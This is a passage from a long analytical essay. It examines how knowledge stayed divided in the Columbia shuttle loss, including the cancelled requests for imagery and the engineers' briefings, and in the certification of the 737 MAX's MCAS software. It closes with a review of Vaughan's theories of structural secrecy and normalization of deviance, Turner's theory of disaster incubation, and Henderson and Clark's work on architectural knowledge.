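| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale contacted the military on 22 January, and Linda Ham stopped the effort that morning |
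| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance, prompted by his staff on the Debris Assessment Team, called Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center | Austin asked the military what a request would involve, and Ham's decision ended this effort too |
| 21 January | Rocha e-mailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering department, on behalf of the whole Debris Assessment Team | Shack replied on 22 January that the orbiter's managers were not asking for outside pictures |

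Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. In the investigators' reconstruction, reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, she heard from Austin on 22 January that he and Hale had contacted the military. Neither had asked her permission, and Hale had not called the official who normally handled such requests. She asked several senior managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and a NASA liaison officer canceled the request within 90 minutes of Hale's first call. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, which was studying the strike, and has said publicly that she did not know its members wanted pictures.

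The team had made Ham's mistake more likely by sending Rocha's request through the engineering department, outside the normal chain of command for a flight. Its members were more comfortable with their own managers and had received little guidance from Ham's team. A request from engineering seemed optional to the shuttle program's managers.

The refusal then caused a second misunderstanding, because the engineers took it as a final answer to their own request when it was partly a response to inquiries by Hale and Austin. United Space Alliance had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory", but most of the team could not explain to investigators what "mandatory" meant. To show that the wing might be badly damaged, they needed the pictures they were trying to justify. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Rocha wrote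 an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed it only to a colleague because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

Ham made her decision mainly because she believed that the crew could not do anything about serious damage even if NASA found it. Turning Columbia so that cameras could photograph the wing would also have interrupted its science experiments, and she and other managers thought that earlier pictures had been too poor to show small areas of damage. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be.

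She was also thinking about the next launch. If foam was a safety problem, Atlantis could not fly on time, and that could delay a space station section that NASA's leaders wanted in orbit by 19 February 2004. On 21 January she wrote to Dittemore that the case made in October for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the October review and had not objected.

The managers knew that foam could destroy an orbiter. An hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and Roe whether the foam's low density ruled out dangerous damage. Austin replied that afternoon that it did not, and named the RCC panels among the most critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom the managers trusted on the heat shield, told Roe that a large enough piece could cause a hole to burn through the skin at 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside. He expected only a shallow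 gouge this time. Schomburg was an expert on tiles, but the managers relied on his opinion without distinguishing between tiles and RCC.

Besides the three requests, the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage:

- On 19 January Rocha asked whether the crew would inspect the wing. Nobody replied.
- Astronaut David Brown had filmed the tank as it fell away and sent down 35 seconds of the video. Nobody asked for the rest, which might have shown the missing foam.
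- People from NASA Headquarters and the government's mapping agency discussed possible military pictures at an unrelated meeting. Nobody followed up.
- The military had begun planning the pictures on 22 January when Ham stopped the work.
- That day two NASA safety officials heard about a possible request in separate conversations. One had been told that the strike was within past experience, and the other, NASA's most senior safety official, left the matter to the shuttle's managers. The board counted these as two opportunities.
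- On 23 January Barbara Conte of Mission Control offered to pursue pictures for Rocha. He declined because he thought the managers would still have to agree. She raised it with Leroy Cain, the flight director for re-entry, who checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue".
- On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight, accepted an offer of pictures from the military, but only at low priority, because Ham's team had already concluded that there was no danger.

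### From the engineers' briefing to the managers' meeting

Late on 23 January, Mission Control e-mailed Columbia's crew about the strike, mainly in case a reporter asked about it. Mission Control assured them that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", although the engineers did not present their analysis until the next morning.

They briefed Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room for the flight, at 7 a.m. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. At 8 a.m. McCormack gave Ham's team an oral summary without the engineers' charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty", but he called Crater NASA's official tool and did not mention how far the foam was outside Crater's tested range. Each time he raised the possibility of damage, Ham asked whether it meant only repairs after landing, and he agreed.

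| What the engineers were unsure of | 7 a.m. briefing | 8 a.m. managers' meeting | Official minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the foam had hit | Stressed as a major uncertainty | Mentioned in one sentence | Absent |
| Whether Crater worked for such a large object | Stressed as a major uncertainty | Absent | Absent |
| Whether an RCC panel was damaged | Little attention, as the briefing focused on tiles | One remark that it would not be a problem | Absent |
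| The result of one unfinished case | Expected to resemble the others | Mentioned as unfinished | Absent |

The minutes left out the strike. A log entry made soon after the meeting recorded only that the flight was in no danger and that some tiles would probably need repair. Some managers listening by telephone could not hear Schomburg's remarks. No one at the meeting asked a technical question about the analysis. NASA's rules required Ham's team to meet every day during a flight, but it met only five times in 16 days.

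The loss of these caveats does not fully explain the outcome, because the engineers had also concluded that the evidence did not show a danger to the crew. Rocha spent the weekend on the unfinished landing gear door case and grew more comfortable after talking to Boeing's analysts. On 26 January he reported that the door would survive, and warned that Ham had probably left Friday's meeting thinking all the work was done. McCormack corrected that impression at the next meeting. When a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues on 27 January whether they agreed the flight was safe, they all said yes, although most of the engineers still wanted pictures.

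Meanwhile, Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, was worried that heat might burst the tires. He arranged simulated landings with two flat tires, outside working hours because astronauts were using the simulator. The results suggested that the crew could survive, but he sent the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson. His concerns never reached Ham's team. Even these engineers were preparing for a dangerous landing and did not consider that Columbia might break up before reaching the runway.

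### Could the crew have been saved?

The board judged that a repair or rescue might have brought the crew home. Ham and Schomburg both believed that nothing could save the crew if the wing was badly damaged. If that were true, pictures would only have shown NASA what was about to happen, but the managers had not examined what they could do.

NASA engineers worked through both options for the investigation. For a repair, spacewalking astronauts would have packed the hole with metal from the cabin and held it in place with a bag of water that would freeze. The engineers could not show that the patch would survive re-entry, so they rated this option high risk. A rescue looked better. Crews were already preparing Atlantis for a launch on 1 March and, by working around the clock, could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's astronauts could have kept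 carbon dioxide in the cabin at acceptable levels until 15 February by limiting their activity. That left five days for Atlantis to reach them and take them aboard.

The plan depended on preparations going smoothly, NASA being willing to send up another crew with the foam problem still unsolved, and managers being certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. That day was 22 January, when Ham stopped the search for pictures. Page's request on 17 January would have left time for pictures and a spacewalk, but the requests on 21 January were probably too late.

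## How did the 737 MAX's flight-control software pass certification?

Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had more than four years to examine the software that brought down two 737 MAX airliners, while Columbia's engineers had about a week to judge how dangerous the foam strike was. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes it did so repeatedly because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing engineers had asked about that kind of failure before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

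Most of the public evidence about Boeing's internal discussions comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff judge both Boeing and the FAA harshly. They worked largely from Boeing's e-mails and test records and from interviews with its managers, so their account of events is better supported than their inferences about motives. They also quote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in which experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification.

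### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits low to the ground. The engines on the previous model had only 17 inches of ground clearance, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. To make room for the new engines, Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher.

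The engines' new position changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the MAX's nose was already high, extra thrust pushed it higher. Pilots also noticed that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled back during a fast, tightening turn that the FAA requires as a test, although FAA rules called for a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

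MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the back edge of the stabilizer that moves with the control column. They trim the plane by tilting the whole stabilizer, which takes a steady load off the column. MCAS tilted it instead to change how the column felt in the pilot's hands. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevator, and pulling back on the column no longer raises the nose.

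This danger was remote in the first design. MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the force of the maneuver passed set limits, which rarely happens on an airline flight, and it could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

### What one false reading could do

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, a small vane on each side of the fuselage near the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Such vanes are easily damaged. A Bloomberg analysis cited by the House committee's staff found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged them on U.S. aircraft.

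MCAS could operate only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off. In those conditions, as the FAA (2020) explained in its review of the aircraft, one persistent false reading started a cycle:

1. The sensor reported a dangerously high angle of attack during normal flight.
2. MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. The pilot used an electric trim switch to tilt it back, then released the switch.
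4. Releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again.
5. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. Unless the pilot had fully reversed the previous movement, the movements added up until the elevator could no longer hold the nose up.

Indonesian investigators tried this in a simulator. After two activations that the pilot did nothing to counter, the column became "too heavy" to move.

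A crew could stop the cycle with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer's trim system, but they first had to recognize what was happening. The same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays, which triggered more warnings. None of these signs normally accompanies a runaway stabilizer, the emergency the switches were meant for. The 737 also had an older function, speed trim, that moved the stabilizer automatically. According to Indonesian investigators, a crew that had never heard of MCAS might think speed trim was moving the stabilizer when MCAS was.

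### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The faulty sensor on Lion Air's aircraft had come from another 737. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, rebuilt it in late 2017 but left it miscalibrated. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, installed it on the left side of the aircraft that would fly as Lion Air 610 the next day. According to the FAA, Boeing's installation test would have caught the error. Investigators could not establish that the mechanic had done the test properly, and the photographs the mechanic gave them as evidence showed a different aircraft.

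On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized the problem and told them to use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stick shaker, the stabilizer's movement and the use of the cutout switches to stop it.

The next crew therefore took over an aircraft with the same fault, not knowing the most useful fact about it. On Flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed 13 minutes after takeoff. The captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200, so inexperience with the 737 is a poor explanation for the crash. The earlier crew, which survived, had an extra person who could watch the stabilizer while the others flew.

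Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after a normal takeoff. The aircraft had no known technical problems before the flight. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

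Investigators disagree about why the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The U.S. accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), objected that a bird had most likely broken off the sensor's vane, and that the report said too little about how the crew had handled the emergency. Both agreed that MCAS had forced the nose down. The design was weak whichever explanation is right, because a bird strike, a wiring fault or a bad calibration could each have produced a false reading that MCAS would act on.

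### The alarm that Boeing disabled by accident

A working alert might have exposed Lion Air's faulty angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash. Boeing intended every MAX to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" if its two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but more than 80 percent of the aircraft could not display it.

Rockwell Collins, a supplier, wrote the display software to Boeing's specification. Some airlines had bought an optional dial that showed the angle of attack. In January 2014 Boeing wanted the message to depend on the dial, but in November it told Collins to keep the two separate. The versions Collins delivered in early 2015 followed the November instruction.

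Boeing then found that the message could appear even when one sensor was sending no valid data, which made any comparison meaningless. In July 2015 Collins corrected this by making the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the message. Boeing retested the software only for the reported fault, confirmed that it was gone, and accepted the change. Nobody seems to have noticed that an aircraft without the dial could no longer show the message.

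Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017. It postponed the fix until 2020 and prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. Boeing maintains that the aircraft was no less safe without the alert. The FAA had not required the alert for safety either, but it did require every feature in the approved design to work. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but with it the crew on the flight to Jakarta, and then the mechanics there, could have known which part to examine.

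### The redesign of March 2016

During flight tests, Boeing's pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. Engineers extended MCAS to cover this condition. Slower air pushes less on the stabilizer, so the stabilizer has to tilt further to have the same effect. The new version could tilt it by 2.5 degrees per activation, about four times as far as before.

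Senior managers met in Everett, Washington, on 30 March 2016 and approved the change, at 8 a.m. according to the House committee's timeline. They included Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer. At 11:16 a.m., Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, e-mailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope," which fairly described MCAS as it was before that morning's change.

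The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not determine whether Forkner knew, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud. Leverkuhn and Teal both said someone should have told Forkner's team, but neither was certain that anyone had.

| Document or person | What happened after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS | Boeing updated them the same day, but found no record of sending them to the FAA |
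| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not add the low-speed operation |
| FAA staff on certification test flights | Saw the new version operate, according to Boeing |
| FAA official dealing with the pilots' manual | Agreed to remove MCAS without knowing of the change |
| Southwest Airlines | Had received a description of the earlier version in 2014; Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from airline documents |

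Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and the House committee's staff accept that some communications mentioned this. But one part of the FAA evaluated the design while another decided what pilots needed to learn, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that pilots working in either process might not know enough about the other. An FAA employee could have watched the new MCAS in flight without realizing that a colleague had approved its removal from the manual based on the old version.

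### How a four-second reaction justified one sensor

Whether MCAS could rely on one sensor depended on its hazard classification. FAA guidance reserves the highest grade, catastrophic, for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. No single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation one grade lower, as hazardous, and its assessment did not call for a second sensor.

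That grade depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed that an unwanted activation would look like an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognize and deal with a runaway within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

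Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too optimistic. In late 2012, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a tight turn in a simulator. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch, could not keep the aircraft from exceeding its speed limit, and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the grade to catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough," but Boeing kept the lower grade.

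Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six versions of its internal requirements for MCAS. The wording hardly changed, even after the redesign made each movement about four times larger. At least four employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf worked on these documents or received copies. The House committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing found no record of sending it the documents.

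Both pilots in the test were test pilots assessing this type of failure, so they had an advantage over an airline crew surprised by it after takeoff. One of them still took more than twice the assumed time to react. However, a test with two pilots is too small to estimate how often airline crews would react too slowly.

The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure in another way. Boeing's assessment considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not, whatever the reason, so testers could make the stabilizer move without feeding the aircraft a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did not get the stick shaker and instrument warnings that such a reading would have caused. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how all these signals together would affect a crew. It found that the crews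 of the two accident flights and of an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely all responded differently, and that none behaved as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing's requirements also stated that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. The same document recorded that the runaway tests had covered only tight turns, not dive recoveries, so Boeing had not tested this requirement against the relevant failure. MCAS broke the requirement in both crashes, so they differ from accidents in which every part meets its requirements but the parts interact dangerously.

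### The questions Boeing's engineers asked

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also authorized to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or had some way of checking the reading. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer studied the flight data, saw the nose rising and falling as MCAS acted repeatedly, and recommended that Boeing investigate.

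On 15 June someone asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That was true only of readings the computer could recognize as faulty. MCAS used one sensor, so the computer could not check a believable but false reading against a second one. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim," meaning a stabilizer far from the position needed for level flight. This later happened to the crews of both planes that crashed.

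At a meeting on 22 June, engineers and pilots decided that MCAS did not need to be redesigned for a false high reading. According to the minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would also be reacting, and MCAS was "small in comparison." The group had noticed that one bad sensor would trigger several systems at once, but they treated the other effects as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB later faulted Boeing for not testing this combination of effects. Boeing later told the House committee that the group had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques. The group also judged repeated MCAS activation no worse than a single activation. Boeing recorded the reasoning in an e-mail and left it out of the formal certification records.

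Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. He was responsible for the MAX's design, testing and certification, yet no engineers reported directly to him. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. They reported instead to the heads of their own specialties.

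Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refueling tanker based on its 767 airliner.

| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements per activation | One | Could repeat while the false reading lasted |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited enough for pilots to counter more easily | Could add up until the elevator could not counter it |
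| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Recognize a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches |

The tanker suggests that Boeing could have foreseen the need for these safeguards, since people elsewhere in the company had designed them into the tanker's system of the same name. Boeing's engineers also had most of the other important facts. The largest gaps in knowledge were between them and the people who approved or flew the MAX.

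| Fact | Boeing's engineers | Teal | FAA certification staff | MAX pilots before the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Knew | Knew | Some knew | Most did not know |
| It used one sensor at a time | Asked about it in 2015 | Did not know | Could not have learned it from Boeing's certification documents | Did not know |
| It could activate repeatedly | Discussed it in 2016 | Did not know | Did not receive Boeing's analysis of it in the certification records | Did not know |
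| A test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react | Recorded it six times | Did not know | No record that Boeing told them | Did not know |
| How a crew would respond to MCAS and all the alarms together | Had not tested it | Had no results to consult | Had no results to consult | Met it for the first time in flight |

### How the FAA divided its review

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, a practice called delegation. The MAX's certification had 91 plans, each covering one area of the design, and by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of them to Boeing.

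MCAS fell under two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and elevator and one for the autopilot and flight-control computer. At first the FAA's own staff were to approve the safety analysis in each plan. In December 2016 the FAA accepted Boeing's stabilizer analysis and delegated the final approval to Boeing employees. In January 2017 it rejected the computer analysis because some information needed correcting, then delegated approval of the final version to Boeing employees as well. It certified the aircraft two months later.

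The FAA can also require an issue paper, which singles out an unusual feature or a disputed question for closer study. Its staff wrote 88 for the MAX, including four on flight controls and two on software. None was about MCAS, partly because of how Boeing had described the system. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact." The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing described it this way in early briefings to the FAA, as a change that would matter only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

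Boeing points out that its employees also told regulators about MCAS by name and described it as new. Both accounts can be true. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that information about MCAS was "so fragmented" and went to such "disconnected groups" that its implications were hard to see. The panel's criticism extended to both organizations:

- Boeing had not presented MCAS "as a complete and integrated function," according to a passage in Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*.
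- The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.
- Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had faced "undue pressures," a finding that also appears in AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

The panel thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. This is plausible, but in another dispute over the MAX, specialists understood a danger and were still overruled. Senior managers accepted the design of the rudder cable, which fragments from a broken engine could damage, even though at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, advised against it.

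The MAX was legally a new version of the 1967 aircraft, so the FAA amended the existing type certificate, its approval of the basic design, instead of issuing a new one. Critics argued that a new certificate would have forced a fuller review. A committee set up by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that it would not have made the aircraft safer, but also found that communication had been fragmented in some cases and that no rule had required an assessment of the operating risks of the whole system. A new certificate would have brought more of the aircraft under review, but the FAA could still have delegated the work on MCAS and accepted the four-second assumption.

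After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. According to the draft, an independent reader could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it connected to other systems. In the same draft, the FAA found no violation of the certification rules.

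## What keeps knowledge apart when it exists?

The FAA's draft finding that nobody had broken its certification rules has a parallel at NASA. In the National Archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found records of people who had followed NASA's procedures. She had begun studying Challenger because it looked like a clear case of managers breaking rules to protect a schedule, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) presents the launch as a mistake rather than misconduct. Some critics reject that conclusion, but her description of how information gets lost is useful even if they are right.

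### Structural secrecy

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) defines structural secrecy as the way "the structure of organizations and their regulatory relations impedes knowledge and understanding" of the work people do. In Vaughan's account, information can fail to arrive even when nobody hides anything and everyone sends the required reports. PSNet's summary for medical readers, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), by contrast, mentions a "tendency toward secrecy within silos", which makes it sound as if groups guarded their information.

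Knowledge stays apart partly because specialists in one task develop a language that people doing another cannot follow. Columbia Magazine reports that Vaughan found an example in the Challenger inquiry when she read an exchange between a member of the Rogers Commission and a NASA manager. She realized that the member had not understood the manager's terms and had therefore misread how NASA made decisions.

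Specialization also affects who speaks. During the Challenger teleconference, some engineers with relevant information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought they knew too little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded that Langley engineers who had worried about Columbia's landing gear explained after the accident that people "need to stick to their expertise". Members of the Debris Assessment Team approved Boeing's Crater analysis although they had trouble understanding it.

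Physical distance made this worse on the night before Challenger's launch. The three sites had no video link. After Thiokol's private discussion, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers in Utah still objected. Vaughan found that the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had been expecting NASA to call off the launch. If each group had known what the other was thinking, they might have interpreted the silence at the end of the call differently.

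Reports also lose detail as they move up. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and senior reviewers received information on all of them. NASA's rules for sharing information widely added to the paperwork, so reviewers relied on summaries and spoken briefings. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, detail was lost because presentations had to get shorter as reviews combined more parts of the shuttle, and because each level had to present a decision that everyone there supported. In this way, Thiokol's 18 pages on the January 1985 damage shrank to one page that left out the temperature finding. Slide layout could matter too. On the main chart about Columbia's foam strike, the headings and the order and size of the bullet points emphasized what managers already believed.

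The warnings themselves were hard to read. Vaughan describes signals of danger as mixed, weak or routine:

- A mixed signal is bad news followed by good news. After a flight with damaged O-rings, several flights might return with none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem.
- A weak signal comes from circumstances that seem unlikely to return. Before the January 1985 launch, the shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of record cold. Engineers wanted more data on temperature, but the work had low priority, partly because nobody expected Florida to be that cold again soon.
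- A routine signal occurs so often that people take it as a sign of normal operation. Foam marks on the tiles reached this point.

When signs of danger were clear, NASA halted launches, sometimes for months. It did so for faulty wiring and for cracks in small metal balls inside a supporting rod, because either problem could plainly destroy a shuttle. This supports Vaughan's view that managers often failed to recognize the danger in the O-rings and the foam. Schedule pressure may still have done harm, since people under pressure may be quicker to read unclear signs as good news.

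The last part of structural secrecy is that regulators and safety staff depended for information on the people they were supposed to check. NASA's own safety offices relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run tests to challenge an engineering analysis. An outside panel had more independence but inspected too rarely to know the details. Reviewers could question what the booster engineers presented, but they had no separate evidence to put in its place. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the Challenger teleconference. Safety staff did attend the meetings about Columbia's foam strike, but they just listened and agreed.

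### How damage comes to seem normal

Structural secrecy explains why outsiders did not step in, but not why the engineers and managers closest to the boosters kept recommending that the shuttle fly. Vaughan attributes those recommendations to the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the design because no disaster has followed.

When O-ring erosion first appeared, engineers treated it as an added risk. They analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and recommended the next flight. They then used that analysis as the standard for judging the next case of damage. Damage that the shuttle survived became part of the accepted experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger departure from the design.

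Vaughan thinks schedule pressure mostly influenced people before they consciously weighed safety against time. On the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline so that a decision could be made before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without reviewing them together first. NASA managers then found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument, so the engineers' concern for the schedule helped weaken their own case against launching.

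Structural secrecy and normalization reinforce each other:

1. Engineers explain a case of damage and classify it as an acceptable risk.
2. Reviewers receive that classification and the analysis behind it, but no other evidence.
3. They approve the flight, which makes the classification official.
4. The shuttle returns safely, and engineers judge the next damage against what NASA has already accepted.

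In practice, all four levels of NASA's review before each launch relied on the same analysis, though an approval could look like four separate judgments.

Even a long run of safe flights also could not rule out a serious danger. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle program's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.96²⁴). The shuttles then flew another 87 missions without a major accident before Columbia was lost. At a risk of 1 percent per mission, the chance of such a run is about 42 percent (0.99⁸⁷). Both calculations make the simplifying assumption that the risk was the same on every flight.

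### Why the same causes survived Challenger

In chapter 8 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of Challenger. According to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, a set of papers that includes one by Vaughan, she wrote most of that chapter, so its agreement with her book does not independently confirm her theory. However, the board adopted her argument after an investigation that drew on more than 200 formal interviews and 30,000 documents, so the evidence about Columbia is new.

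The argument begins with the White House and Congress, which approved ambitious plans for the shuttle and then limited its budget. NASA responded by treating an experimental vehicle like a scheduled transport service. It gave contractors more work while cutting the staff who oversaw them, so it depended more on the contractors' judgment. NASA made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, but managers later undid some of them. By 2003 some people held more than one safety job at once, and at least one held three. Investigators then asked for data on trends across flights, the kind of comparison that had been missing with Challenger seventeen years earlier. They were surprised by how long NASA took to produce it.

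The differences between Challenger and Columbia make a single explanation harder. The discussion about Challenger involved 34 people on one evening and followed a fixed procedure. News of Columbia's foam strike spread through NASA within a day, and engineers at several centers formed groups and exchanged e-mails without waiting for orders. Since so many people had heard about the strike, blocked information cannot be the whole explanation. Columbia's engineers lacked a recognized route from their informal discussions to someone who could order pictures.

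Foam also caused less alarm than the O-rings did. Booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before Challenger, and the board found nothing similar about foam. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan suggests this was because, even before the first shuttle flew, NASA expected some damage to the heat-shield tiles and budgeted for replacements. NASA therefore recorded foam damage as a maintenance cost, and engineers never had to decide to tolerate it as they had with the O-rings.

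In the chapter, the board wrote that NASA downgraded both problems over time, moving the booster joint from the highest hazard grade to 1R, the grade for parts with a backup. But according to the earlier Rogers Commission report, NASA did the opposite in 1982, when it removed the R. An official downgrade therefore fits the foam better than the O-rings, whose formal warning grew more serious while confidence stayed high.

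The board held that people remain responsible for their actions, but that replacing them would leave the underlying problems in place. Linda Ham's job is an example of such a problem, because she managed Columbia's flight and was also due to manage launch preparations for the next one. Anyone in that position would have had to weigh a possible danger to the current crew against a delay to the next mission.

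### Other explanations for divided knowledge

Barry Turner published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978, before any shuttle had flown. He studied accidents and disasters (85 by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's count) and found that most had a long incubation period in which people ignored or misread the warnings. During this period, different groups hold different information about a problem and so understand it differently. Turner called this the variable disjunction of information.

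One of his cases was a rail crash at Hixon, England, in January 1968. A road vehicle carrying a 120-ton transformer was slowly crossing an automatic level crossing when an express train hit it, killing 11 people. The crossing gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the vehicle needed about a minute to get across. A sign told drivers of exceptional loads to telephone the signalman first, but the crew did not. The railway knew how soon a train would arrive after the warning, and the haulage company knew how slowly its vehicle moved. The company had complained to the railway after a near miss at a similar crossing in 1966.

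Turner's theory applies even to organizations that share no management, as at Hixon, while Vaughan's is mainly about hierarchies and the bodies that oversee them. Turner also predicted, as Vaughan did not, that people would concentrate on a visible, well-defined problem, which he called a decoy, while a vaguer and more dangerous one developed. On the morning of Challenger's launch, managers discussed the ice on the pad. Columbia's engineers spent most of their effort on the tiles and the landing gear door, for which they had methods of analysis, and little on the wing's front edge.

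In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark study why successful companies lose their markets. They distinguish component knowledge, or how each part works, from architectural knowledge, or how the parts fit and work together. Once a product's design is settled, a company builds its departments and routines around it. Its engineers keep learning about the parts but stop asking how they are linked, so they may handle a completely new part well but miss a change in how familiar parts interact.

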